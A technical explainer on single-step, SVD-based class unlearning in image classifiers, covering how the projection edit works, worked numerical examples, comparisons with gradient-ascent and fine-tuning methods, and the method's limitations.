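# Single-Step Class Unlearning in Image Classifiers Without Gradient Descent: How Subspace Methods Work and Where They Fail

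## Removing a class from a trained image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Class unlearning means changing a trained classifier so that it behaves as if one or more classes had never been in its training data. Much of the motive comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for their data to be deleted, but deleting the files does not undo their effect on the network's weights. In a face recogniser with one class per person, fulfilling such a request means removing a class.

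Most unlearning methods train the network further, in small steps that follow the gradient of a loss. Subspace methods calculate the change to the weights directly. They look for the directions in which a class's activations (the numbers each layer receives as input) vary, and make the layers less sensitive to those directions. *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) presents one such method, based on singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix.

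CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It has ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose someone has trained a network on all ten and now wants to remove "cat". Cat is the forget class, and the other nine are the retain classes. The edited network should still tell a truck from a ship, and it should respond to a photograph of a cat as a network trained without cat photographs would. A request can also name several classes, up to one fewer than the total under the definition in *DISCERN* (2026).

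### Deleting a class is not like deleting scattered images

In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish class-wise forgetting from random data forgetting, where the images to remove come from all the classes. The two tasks call for opposite results. Removing 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random removes about 500 cat images. A network retrained without them still trains on about 4,500 other cat images, so it should recognise the deleted ones about as well as cat images it has never seen.

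*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a retrained network's accuracy on the deleted images and its test accuracy. If the deleted set F is chosen at random, the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2|F|ε²). For 5,000 images and a gap of two percentage points, this is less than 4%. The two accuracies can also be close when only part of a class is deleted. In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, Hoang, Rana and colleagues deleted 500 images of a single CIFAR-10 class and retrained. The new network misclassified 9.28% of the deleted images, close to its 9.78% error on the test set.

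Driving accuracy on those 500 images to zero would therefore damage the network. If all 5,000 cat images are removed, however, accuracy on cats should be zero, because a network trained without the label "cat" would not learn to predict it. Subspace methods also depend on removing the whole class. Kodge and colleagues note that their method assumes the forgotten and retained images are distributed differently enough for a few samples to show the difference, and that forgetting a random subset of the training data would require a modified method.

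### The retrained model as reference

An unlearned model is judged against a retrained model, which is a network trained from scratch without the forget class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) defines the retrained model as the weights that minimise the average loss over the retained images alone. It serves as the reference because the labelled cat images cannot have influenced it. Kodge and colleagues require the edited network to be functionally indistinguishable from the retrained one, meaning that the two give nearly the same output for every test image, including cats. Their weights can still be quite different. Retraining runs from different random starts do not agree exactly either, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compare 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones.

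Retraining gives the right answer by definition, but it takes computing time for each new request. It also requires the training data, which may not be available. Hoang and colleagues note that privacy rules may forbid keeping the training set indefinitely, so retraining would mean collecting it again. Kodge and colleagues add that companies often hold only the trained model, and that access to data can carry a charge per item. Kodge's team lacked the resources to retrain a model on ImageNet, the thousand-class dataset in their largest experiments, so they judged their results there by the pattern that retrained models had shown on smaller datasets.

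A network retrained without cats still assigns a class to every cat photograph, because it always outputs the highest-scoring class. Kodge and colleagues found that a retrained CIFAR-10 network labelled many cats as dogs. The original network already tended to confuse the two, with a confusion rate of 8.0% between cat and dog, against 3.1% for cat and bird, the next highest. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* that a network retrained without "automobile" mostly labels cars as trucks. The features a network uses to recognise dogs also respond to cats, and without cats in the training data it doesn't learn to separate the two. An edited network that spread cats evenly over the other nine classes would therefore match the retrained network less closely than one that labelled them as dogs.

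The retrained network's internal features still contain information about cats. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, trained a simple linear classifier on the features inside retrained networks and found that it could still recognise the absent classes, more easily in the more accurate networks. Making a network behave like the retrained reference is therefore a separate goal from removing all usable information about the class.

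### Measuring the result

Retain accuracy is the percentage of test images from the retain classes that the network labels correctly, and forget accuracy is the same percentage for the forget class. Some researchers, including Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Unlearn*, a benchmark of 18 unlearning methods, calculate both on training images instead. Unlearning accuracy is 100 minus forget accuracy. Jia and colleagues, who measure it on the forgotten training images, stress that the target is the retrained model's score, so a higher value is not always better. The target is 100 for the cat class and 9.28 for the 500 images that Hoang and colleagues deleted.

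A class can be removed from an image classifier with almost no loss of accuracy on the others. Kodge and colleagues retrained networks of one common architecture on CIFAR-10 without the forget class. Averaged over the ten possible choices of that class, retain accuracy was 94.81%, against 94.89% for the original network. Forget accuracy was zero, but that score is easy to reach without removing what a network has learned about the class. The same researchers observe that adding a large negative constant to the "cat" output stops the network from ever choosing "cat" and leaves everything else in the weights unchanged.

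A membership inference attack predicts from a model's behaviour whether given data was in its training set. An unlearned model does well if the attack gives the same result on the forgotten images as it does for a retrained model.

### Unlearning by gradient steps

Ordinary training is gradient descent: calculate how the loss on a batch of images changes with each weight, then move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent flips the sign for the images to be forgotten, so that each step makes the network worse at cats. Fine-tuning ignores the cats and continues ordinary training on the nine retain classes, on the expectation that performance on cats will decay without practice. Many methods combine them. With g_f for the gradient on forgotten images, g_r for the gradient on retained ones and η for the step size, the update to the weights θ is

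θ ← θ + η·g_f − η·g_r.

On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues found that one run of fine-tuning took 6% of the computing time of retraining, and one run of gradient ascent took 2%. These figures exclude the search for settings that work. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss on the cat images can keep rising long after the network has stopped recognising them, and every further step disturbs weights that the other classes use. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate and duration, and most runs either left the network almost unchanged or broke it.

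Results from two other groups show how much the outcome depends on such choices. Both applied plain gradient ascent to the same type of network on CIFAR-10, where retraining gives a retain accuracy of about 94.8%. Kodge and colleagues reduced forget accuracy to zero, but retain accuracy fell to 69.9%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues kept retain accuracy at 90.3%, but the network still labelled 14.1% of the forgotten class correctly. Their fine-tuned networks forgot the class completely but had a retain accuracy of 85.6%, so extra training on the retained images does not guarantee that a network stays accurate on them.

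There are competing explanations for why gradient ascent has trouble with unlearning. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute it to statistical dependence between forgotten and retained data. Their argument is strongest for random subsets, where lowering accuracy is the wrong aim anyway, and they did not test whole classes. It should still apply in part to classes that have much in common, such as cats and dogs. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) focuses instead on the gradients of the forgotten images. When these are strongly aligned with one another, ascent follows a single stable direction and tends to stagnate or oscillate. Images of one class plausibly have more closely aligned gradients than a random set does.

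Remedies exist, but they tend to add settings that need tuning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, makes the ascent step a user-chosen fraction of the descent step. Cadet and colleagues tried 300 configurations per method to make their comparison fair. Gradient ascent still did badly, but well-tuned fine-tuning was a reliable baseline. Gradient methods can work, so the case for subspace methods rests on the tuning and retained images that gradient methods need.

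### Layers, subspaces and projections

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If the input x is a list of n activations and the matrix W has m rows and n columns, the layer calculates Wx, a list of m numbers, and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, does the same multiplication on each patch of its input, flattened into a list. With 64 input channels and 3-by-3 filters, each patch becomes a list of 576 numbers.

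An activation vector x is a point in n-dimensional space. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a few chosen directions, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Projecting x onto a subspace keeps the part of x that lies inside it. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, the projection is Px, where P = UUᵀ, and the remainder is (I − P)x, where I is the identity matrix. For example, projecting x = (2, 1) onto the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to u. Because W((I − P)x) = (W(I − P))x, removing a direction from the activations has the same effect as replacing the weight matrix W with W(I − P). A subspace method can therefore edit the weights with one matrix multiplication.

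The directions come from singular value decomposition (SVD). The activation vectors of many images form the columns of a matrix A, which SVD factorises as A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, one for each direction. Direction i's share of the activations' total squared length is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. For example, singular values of 6, 3 and 2 have squares of 36, 9 and 4, so the shares are 73%, 18% and 8%, and the first two directions together cover more than 90%. Kodge and colleagues call this share the variance explained, although it is not strictly variance because their formula does not subtract the average activation first. If a class's activations all lie far from the origin in one direction, that direction will rank first even if the images hardly differ along it.

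Three families of network recur in this research. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers with ordinary matrix layers at the end. ResNets add each block's input to its output through a shortcut, which makes deep networks easier to train. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and combine information across them through an operation called attention. In the base-size transformer that Kodge and colleagues edited, each block contains four 768 by 768 weight matrices for attention and two others, of 768 by 3,072 and 3,072 by 768. Their VGG11 has 9.8 million parameters, their ResNet18 11.2 million and the transformer 86.6 million. A technique that edits only convolutional and ordinary matrix layers covers more than 99.7% of the parameters in all three.

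### Gradient Projection Memory

Unlearning methods adopted the use of SVD on activations from continual learning, which has the opposite aim of preserving what a network has learned. Continual learning trains one network on a series of tasks, and its chief difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on the old ones. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) proposed preventing this by restricting the directions in which later training can move the weights.

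For a layer with output Wx, target y and squared-error loss ½‖Wx − y‖², the gradient with respect to W is (Wx − y)xᵀ. Every row is a multiple of x, so a training step can change W only along directions present in the inputs. After the network has learned a task, the method passes a small sample of the task's images through it, collects the activations at each layer and applies SVD. It stores enough of the leading directions to account for a set share of the activations' squared length, between 95% and 100% in the experiments. If M holds the stored directions as columns, training on the next task replaces each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ. The accumulated change ΔW is then nearly perpendicular to the old inputs, so for an old input x the layer's output is almost unchanged, (W + ΔW)x ≈ Wx.

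Saha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks of ten classes. A sample of 125 of each task's 4,750 training images was enough; on other datasets they used 100 or 300. Average accuracy after all ten tasks was 72.5%, with essentially no forgetting, compared with 79.6% for a network trained on all ten tasks at once.

For unlearning, the number of directions matters more than the accuracy. In one run, 98 of the 2,048 dimensions in the last layer before the classifier covered 97% of the squared length for the first task. Each later task added about a hundred new directions in that layer, whereas in the first convolutional layer the tasks added seven, then three, then none. Early layers seem to reuse the same directions for all classes, while late layers use separate directions for each group of classes. If that holds for single classes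 too, an edit could target the directions specific to one class.

*Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning* (2023) adapts the technique by applying SVD to each class separately instead of to a whole task, and *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) extends it to training spread across many devices. Hoang and colleagues applied it to unlearning. Their method takes gradient steps that raise the loss on the forgotten images, but projects each step away from the directions that the retained data occupy. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, this took 88 seconds, compared with 1,021 for retraining. Kodge and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Gradient Projection Memory, kept the small samples and the SVD but dropped the gradient steps. They used the directions to decide which part of a layer's input the weights should stop responding to.

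## Finding the subspaces of retained and forgotten activations

The SVD method starts from two small sets of training images, one from the retain classes and one from the forget class. To remove "cat" from a CIFAR-10 network, Kodge and colleagues use 900 cat images and 100 images from each of the other nine classes. They pass both sets through the trained network and record the inputs to each layer. This gives each layer one matrix of retained activations and one of cat activations, which SVD factorises separately.

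This half of the method uses labels only to sort the images into the two sets, and it uses no loss or gradients. All the recorded activations come from the original network, so the decomposition of one layer does not depend on changes made to another.

### The representation matrix

Kodge and colleagues call the matrix of recorded inputs a representation matrix. It is easy to build for a linear layer because each image contributes one activation vector as a column. If the layer receives n activations per image and the sample has K images, the matrix has n rows and K columns.

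A convolutional layer takes many patches from each image, and unfolding copies each patch into its own column. With C input channels and k by k filters, each column holds C·k·k numbers, and each image gives h·w columns, one for each position in the layer's output. If each filter's weights are written as a row of C·k·k numbers, the convolution becomes one matrix product, in which each entry is the response of one filter at one position. Placing K unfolded images side by side gives a matrix with C·k·k rows and h·w·K columns, the size stated in *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning* (2021).

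In the network that Saha and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, for example, the second convolutional layer receives 64 channels of 14 by 14 activations and applies 128 filters of 3 by 3, which fit in 12 by 12 positions. One image therefore unfolds into a 576 by 144 matrix. Multiplying the 128 by 576 weight matrix by this matrix gives 128 output channels at 144 positions. For a sample of 125 images, the representation matrix is 576 by 18,000. Most activations appear in it several times because neighbouring patches overlap.

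SVD of this matrix gives 576 directions, regardless of the number of images used. Each direction is a pattern across a 3 by 3 patch and 64 channels, so it describes a local feature rather than a whole animal. Patches of the sofa behind a cat also enter the forget matrix in the same way as patches of the cat's face.

The number of columns also limits how many directions can be found, because a matrix cannot have more nonzero singular values than columns. This limit has no effect in the second convolutional layer, where the matrix has 576 rows and 18,000 columns, and 125 of the 576 directions covered 97% of the squared length. The last layer before the classifier in the same network receives 2,048 activations, but 125 images supply only 125 columns. Covering 97% there took 98 of the 125 possible directions, and a larger sample might have needed more.

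In a vision transformer, Kodge and colleagues apply the method to every linear layer, including the six in each block, none of which needs unfolding. They do not edit the normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, or the positional embeddings, which encode where each patch lies in the image. They justify this by the small number of parameters involved, 190,464 in the base-size transformer and 5,504 in VGG11. The small count is weak evidence that these parameters have little influence, since a single normalisation parameter can rescale a whole channel. However, a normalisation layer's output goes into the next linear layer, where the edit can act on it.

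### Why the directions need weights

Write R_r for a layer's representation matrix of retained images and R_f for that of forgotten images. SVD gives

R_r = U_r Σ_r V_rᵀ and R_f = U_f Σ_f V_fᵀ.

The columns of U_r and the singular values in Σ_r describe the retain space, and U_f and Σ_f describe the forget space in the same way. The forget space covers everything that cat photographs produce at that layer, including edges, fur and grass, much of which also occurs in photographs of dogs and deer. The second half of the method handles this overlap by making the weights less sensitive to what the forget space contains and the retain space does not.

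The method builds one projection matrix from each space and compares the matrices, because the directions of the two spaces cannot be matched one to one. For example, the first direction of the forget space may be a mixture of several directions of the retain space.

The ordinary projection matrix UUᵀ would not work here. U contains a full set of n perpendicular directions, and any activation vector is the sum of its parts along them, so UUᵀ is the identity matrix. The projections for the cat images and the retained images would therefore be the same, nothing would be in the forget space without also being in the retain space, and the edit would leave the weights unchanged.

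One way out is to keep only the leading directions, as Gradient Projection Memory does. Kodge and colleagues keep all the directions and give each a weight λ between 0 and 1. With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the scaled projections are

P_r = U_r Λ_r U_rᵀ and P_f = U_f Λ_f U_fᵀ.

P_f multiplies an activation vector's component along each direction i of the forget space by a weight λ_i between 0 and 1, so it nearly removes components whose weights are close to 0.

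### The importance formula

Let s_i be direction i's share of the activations' total squared length. The weight of the direction is

λ_i = α·s_i / ((α − 1)·s_i + 1).

This is equation 2 of Kodge and colleagues' paper, with the numerator and denominator divided by the sum of the squared singular values. The user chooses a positive scaling coefficient α separately for the retain space (α_r) and the forget space (α_f). At α = 1, each weight equals its share. Every weight rises towards 1 as α increases and falls towards 0 as α approaches 0.

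| Share of squared length | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 3 | Weight at α = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.917 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The rows are separate examples, since the shares within one layer add up to 1. A rearrangement of the formula makes the role of α easier to see:

λ / (1 − λ) = α · s / (1 − s).

So α multiplies the odds. A direction gets a weight of one half when its share is 1/(α + 1), which is 25% at α = 3 and about 1% at α = 100. For CIFAR-10, Kodge and colleagues settled on α = 100 for the retain space and α = 3 for the forget space. A direction that holds 1% of the squared length in both spaces then gets a weight of about half in the retain space and 3% in the forget space. These settings substantially protect even fairly weak directions of the retained images and make only the strong directions of the cat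 images candidates for removal.

The same pair of coefficients applies to every layer, although layers differ in width. If all the directions in a layer had equal shares, α = 100 would give each a weight of 0.68 in a layer with 48 inputs, but only 0.05 in one with 2,048. Real activations concentrate in far fewer directions, which narrows the difference. Even so, a given α does not have the same effect in every layer.

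The formula has a forerunner in continual learning. Gradient Projection Memory treats all its stored directions as equally important and blocks any change along them. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, found this too restrictive for new tasks and blocked each direction only in proportion to a weight,

λ_i = (α + 1)·σ_i / (α·σ_i + σ₁),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Here the strongest direction always gets a weight of exactly 1, and the others are measured against it. For singular values of 6, 3 and 2 and α = 1, the weights are 1, 0.67 and 0.5. The unlearning formula with the same α gives 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, because it uses squares and compares each direction with the total. No direction gets the full weight unless it accounts for all the activations. Saha and Roy also still discarded the weak directions with a threshold before weighting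 the rest. In the unlearning method, the weights do both jobs.

### What the samples must show

The estimated subspaces depend on which images are sampled. A feature that none of the sampled cats has will not appear in the forget space, so the edit cannot target it. Features missing from the retain sample are not protected from the edit. If that sample contains no dogs, for example, the directions that dogs share with cats can appear to belong only to cats. On ImageNet, Kodge and colleagues used a single image for each of the 999 retained classes. One image cannot show the variation within a class, so the method has to rely on the classes sharing many features.

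In convolutional layers, each image supplies many patches, so a small sample of images provides more data. But patches from the same image are not independent, so a hundred patches from one photograph of a black cat give little information about ginger cats.

The two sets of activations must also differ in distribution. If the forget set were a random tenth of the training images instead of a class, both matrices would, with enough samples, have nearly the same directions and the same shares. The edit would remove a fraction of about λ_f·(1 − λ_r) along each direction, where λ_r and λ_f are the direction's weights in the retained and forgotten spaces. For a share of 0.1 and the CIFAR-10 coefficients, that is 0.25 × (1 − 0.917), or 2%, and no other share gives much more. This small change would affect retained and forgotten images alike. Whole classes differ more than random subsets do, but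 closely related classes still overlap and are harder to separate.

### High variance does not guarantee usefulness

The formula ranks directions by how much of the activations they account for. A direction's rank can differ from how much the network relies on it to recognise a cat, which is what matters for unlearning.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows this. A small network learned to output two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to calculate and one hard. It output both perfectly on new data, and its last layer used them in the same way, with a linear classifier for each. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations entering that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the original report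 of these experiments, measures the variance explained by regressing the activations on the value of the feature. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so part of it came from the order of learning. Features that are common in the data also tend to explain more variance. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers.

If each of these features occupied one direction of a forget space, with shares of 0.5 and 0.05, the formula at α = 3 would give them weights of 0.75 and 0.14. The edit would then leave at least 86% of the hard feature in place, and a later layer with large enough weights can still use a faint signal. Raising α to 100 would increase the hard feature's weight to 0.84, but also that of every other direction of the same size, including those that cats share with other classes. The experiment did not involve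 unlearning, so it shows how the method could miss a feature but not how often it does.

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the method some theoretical support by linking the size of a direction's variance to how strongly the loss depends on it. Well-trained networks become almost insensitive to features that are irrelevant to the task, so what still varies strongly is probably useful. This is compatible with the experiment, because high-variance directions can matter even if some low-variance directions matter just as much. But a direction can be useful for the task as a whole without being useful for recognising cats. For example, a direction that separates animals from vehicles may be strong in the cat activations without helping to identify which animal is in the picture.

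### The effect of not centring

Statisticians usually subtract the average from their data before applying SVD, a step called centring. Kodge and colleagues do not centre the activations, and this omission can reverse the ranking of the directions.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and the sample has two cats, with activations (3, 1) and (3, −1). Without centring, the direction (1, 0) accounts for 18 of the total squared length of 20, and (0, 1) accounts for the other 2. Their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so their weights at α = 3 are 0.96 and 0.25. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), removes what the two cats have in common and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first direction now has a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1.

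Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, show when the first uncentred direction is close to the direction of the average. Their bound implies that the squared sine of the angle between them is at most the largest variance along any direction divided by the squared length of the average. In the example this ratio is 1/9, which guarantees an angle below 20 degrees (the actual angle is zero). *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) also finds that the leading uncentred direction tends to line up with the average.

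Many convolutional networks, including Saha and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, set negative activations to zero before passing them to the next layer. The average activations of each class therefore lie away from the origin, and the averages of any two classes point at least partly in the same direction. As a result, the first direction of the forget space is likely to mix features typical of cats with features typical of all images, and the method depends on the retain space to protect the shared features.

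Leaving the average in may still suit unlearning, because some researchers identify a class by its average activation. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier SVD-based projection as heuristic and without theoretical guarantees. It starts instead from neural collapse, a pattern seen late in training in which the activations entering the classifier cluster tightly around one average per class. Each class then corresponds to a single direction, that of its average. The paper's proof of optimality assumes this pattern and an equal, round spread of activations around each average. Where the pattern holds, almost all the squared length of the cat activations lies along the cat average, so uncentred SVD would rank nearly the same direction first. Activations in earlier layers may not cluster as tightly.

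*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) presents DAMP, which flattens each layer's input and averages it over the images of a class to get one vector per class and layer. An average is easier to estimate from a few images than a full set of directions and their shares. However, it blurs features that vary from cat to cat, such as coat colour, whereas SVD can give each feature its own direction.

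## Building the one-step weight edit

The SVD method combines each layer's two scaled projections, P_r for the retained images and P_f for the cats, into what Kodge and colleagues call the class-discriminatory projection matrix:

P_dis = P_f(I − P_r) = P_f − P_f P_r.

The activation vector x is a row, so a layer with weight matrix W outputs xWᵀ, and a product of matrices acts on x from left to right. In xP_f(I − P_r), P_f keeps the part of x that lies along strong directions of the forget space, and I − P_r then removes what the retain space accounts for in that part. The method treats the remainder, xP_dis, as specific to cats and subtracts it from the activation, which leaves x − xP_dis, or x(I − P_dis).

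As with an ordinary projection, one change to the weights has the same effect as this subtraction. With activations written as rows, the new weights contain a transpose, because transposing a product reverses the order of its factors:

x(I − P_dis)Wᵀ = x(W(I − P_dis)ᵀ)ᵀ.

The method therefore replaces W with W(I − P_dis)ᵀ. The edited network has as many weights as before and runs at the same speed. In a convolutional layer, the method then reshapes each edited row of W back into a filter. It leaves biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, unchanged.

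The edit applies to every photograph, whether or not it shows a cat, so retained images are unaffected only to the extent that xP_dis is small for them.

### A two-dimensional example

Take a last layer with two inputs and two outputs, a "dog" score and a "cat" score. All dog activations lie along (1, 0) and all cat activations along (0.707, 0.707). The first input could stand for features that dogs and cats share, and the second for features that only cats have. Each sample has a single direction that holds all of its squared length, so the importance formula gives that direction a weight of 1 at any α. With semicolons between the rows, the matrices are

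P_r = [1, 0; 0, 0], P_f = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] and P_dis = [0, 0.5; 0, 0.5].

For the cat activation, xP_dis is (0, 0.707). Subtracting it leaves (0.707, 0), which lies on the dogs' line and is equivalent to a weaker dog activation. For the dog activation, xP_dis is (0, 0.5), so (1, 0) becomes (1, −0.5). The dog activation changes because part of it, (0.5, 0.5), lies along the cat direction. The retain space covers only the first coordinate of that part, so the edit subtracts the second coordinate, 0.5, from a coordinate that was zero.

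Suppose the dog score has weights (1, −1) and the cat score has weights (0, 1). The edit changes them to (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The table gives the resulting scores and the scores from multiplying the same two factors in the opposite order.

| P_dis used in the edit | Dog photo: dog score, cat score | Cat photo: dog score, cat score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original network) | 1, 0 | 0, 0.71 |
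| P_f(I − P_r) | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.71, 0 |
| (I − P_r)P_f | 1, 0 | 0, 0.35 |

With the published order, the layer labels the cat as a dog. The dog keeps its label by a wider margin than before, but with other weights the same shift could cause an error. When all weights are 0 or 1, xP_dis is always perpendicular to the retain space, so retained activations move only in directions absent from the activations of the sampled retained images.

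Kodge and colleagues also demonstrated the edit on a small trained network with two inputs and four classes of points, centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). After they removed the class at (1, 1), the network divided that region among the neighbouring classes. Its accuracy was 97.43%, compared with 97.33% for a retrained network.

### Why the order of the factors matters

With the order reversed, the dog activation stays at (1, 0), because I − P_r maps it to zero before P_f is applied. The cat activation shrinks to (0.354, 0.354) but keeps its direction, so both scores shrink by the same factor and the classifier still labels it "cat".

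The two edits differ because P_f and P_r do not commute. In the example, P_f P_r is [0.5, 0; 0.5, 0], while P_r P_f is [0.5, 0.5; 0, 0]. Two such matrices commute only if they share a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which here would require the cat line to coincide with the dog line or be perpendicular to it.

This is also why the transpose in W(I − P_dis)ᵀ matters. P_f and P_r are each symmetric, so transposing P_f(I − P_r) gives (I − P_r)P_f. A programmer who left out the transpose would apply the reversed edit, and the code would run without an error because both matrices have the same size.

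The published edit distorts the dog activation most at 45 degrees, the angle in the example. If the cat line makes an angle φ with the dog line, the edit moves the dog activation to (1, −½ sin 2φ) and the cat activation to (cos φ, 0). At 60 degrees, the dog activation's second coordinate is −0.43, and the cat activation has half its original length. At 90 degrees, the dog activation does not change and the cat activation becomes zero. At very small angles, neither activation changes much.

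In a real layer, no direction holds all of the squared length, so the weights are below 1 and both effects are weaker. Suppose the dog and cat directions each hold half of their sample's squared length, with the rest in dimensions outside this plane. The CIFAR-10 coefficients (α_r = 100, α_f = 3) then give weights of 0.99 and 0.75. The cat activation becomes (0.70, 0.18), which keeps a quarter of its second coordinate, and the dog activation becomes (0.996, −0.375).

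Le and colleagues criticise the SVD method for lacking geometric consistency, and the example shows one such inconsistency. A true projection changes nothing when applied a second time, but applying I − P_dis again moves the dog activation from (1, −0.5) to (1, −0.75). Their own method multiplies activations by I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², where w holds the classifier's weights for the forgotten class. That matrix is symmetric, so the question of factor order does not arise. Under the idealised geometry they assume, it also leaves the directions of the retained classes evenly spaced. The SVD method's order of factors is justified by how well the edited networks perform.

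### Editing the input or the output

Kodge and colleagues compared three versions that differ in where the matrix acts. None of them reverses the factors, so the comparison does not test their order. The standard version suppresses part of a layer's input. The second suppresses part of the output. It calculates P_dis from the layer's output activations and multiplies the weights from the other side, giving (I − P_dis)ᵀW. It can also act on information in the biases and normalisation layers. The third edits both input and output.

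On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, editing the input gave an average retain accuracy of 94.19% and a forget accuracy of 0.03%. Editing the output gave 91.44% and 1.05%, and editing both gave 93.96% and 0.21%. On VGG11, all three versions kept retain accuracy between 90.7% and 91.8%, with forget accuracy of 0.15% or less. Only output editing on ResNet18 differs clearly from the standard version, since the other gaps in retain accuracy are no larger than the variation between forget classes. Extending the edit to the biases and normalisation parameters therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy.

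### Searching for the scaling coefficients

The edit depends on the two scaling coefficients. If α_r is very large, P_r approaches the identity matrix, P_dis approaches zero and the weights barely change. If α_r is very small, P_r protects nothing, and the edit removes every strong direction of the cat activations, including those the classifier needs to recognize dogs. Raising α_f strengthens the removal.

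Kodge and colleagues choose the pair of α values by grid search, trying every combination from two short lists. For each pair, they calculate new weights for the directions, edit all the layers and measure the finished network's accuracy on a subset of the training images. Every trial starts from the original network, so the edits do not accumulate. The search reuses the same SVDs because α changes only the weights of the directions. Since a larger α_f lowers retain accuracy, they stop the loop over α_f early to save time.

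| Dataset | α_r tried | α_f tried | Pairs | Best pair (α_r, α_f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10, 30, 100, 300, 1000 | 3 | 5 | 100, 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100, 300, 1000 | 3, 10, 30, 100 | 12 | 1000, 30 |
| ImageNet | 30, 100, 300, 1000, 3000 | 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 | 25 | 3000, 30 for VGG11; 100, 10 for the base-size transformer |

For CIFAR-100 and for VGG11 on ImageNet, the best α_r is the largest value on the list, so a larger one might have done better. The best values also depend on the model as well as the dataset. A base-size transformer that cuts its images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels instead of 16 by 16 needed 300 and 30.

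To rank the edited networks, the search calculates

score = acc_r · (1 − acc_f/100),

where acc_r and acc_f are the percentages of retained and forgotten images that the network labels correctly. A network with 94% on the retained images and 0% on the cats scores 94. One with 95% and 2% scores 95 × 0.98 = 93.1, so the search prefers the first. But 95% and 1% gives 94.05, which narrowly beats 94% and 0%. Near zero, a percentage point of forget accuracy costs about as much as a point of retain accuracy. Someone who has to honour a deletion request might want a stricter rule.

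The search starts with the original network as the best so far, but with 95% accuracy on both sets, that network scores only 4.75. A network that labelled every CIFAR-10 photograph "truck" would score 11.1, because it would get one of the nine retained classes right and no cats. The search can therefore return a badly damaged network if the lists contain no good pair, so the user has to check retain accuracy as well as which pair it selected.

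A more basic limitation is that the score depends only on the labels that the network outputs. It is the same whether the edited network labels cats as trucks or as dogs, and merely blocking the "cat" output is enough for a perfect forgetting score. When Hatami and colleagues tested such blocking with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, retain accuracy was 86.82% and forget accuracy was zero, compared with 85.96% and zero for retraining. The search's formula would therefore score blocking higher than retraining.

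Kodge and colleagues consider the search necessary, and suggest that some classes need different coefficients because they are harder to separate from the rest. Their algorithm repeats the search for each request. But they report a single best pair of coefficients for each combination of dataset and network, which suggests that one setting can work for many classes.

Another group had less success with one setting for all classes. *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* (2026), which introduces a projection method called MUpHT, compares it with a method labelled GF, apparently the SVD method. The comparison tried α_r values between 1 and 1000 and α_f values between 1 and 100, and kept the pair with the best average result over all classes. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, unlearning accuracy averaged 94.1, so the edited networks still recognised about 6% of the forgotten images. The standard deviation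 was 8.8 points, which is consistent with a shared setting suiting some classes much better than others. Other differences between the two groups' experiments may also have contributed to the weaker result.

### Spaces from the unedited network

The method computes all the spaces from the original network, so editing an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, whose edits were based on the original inputs.

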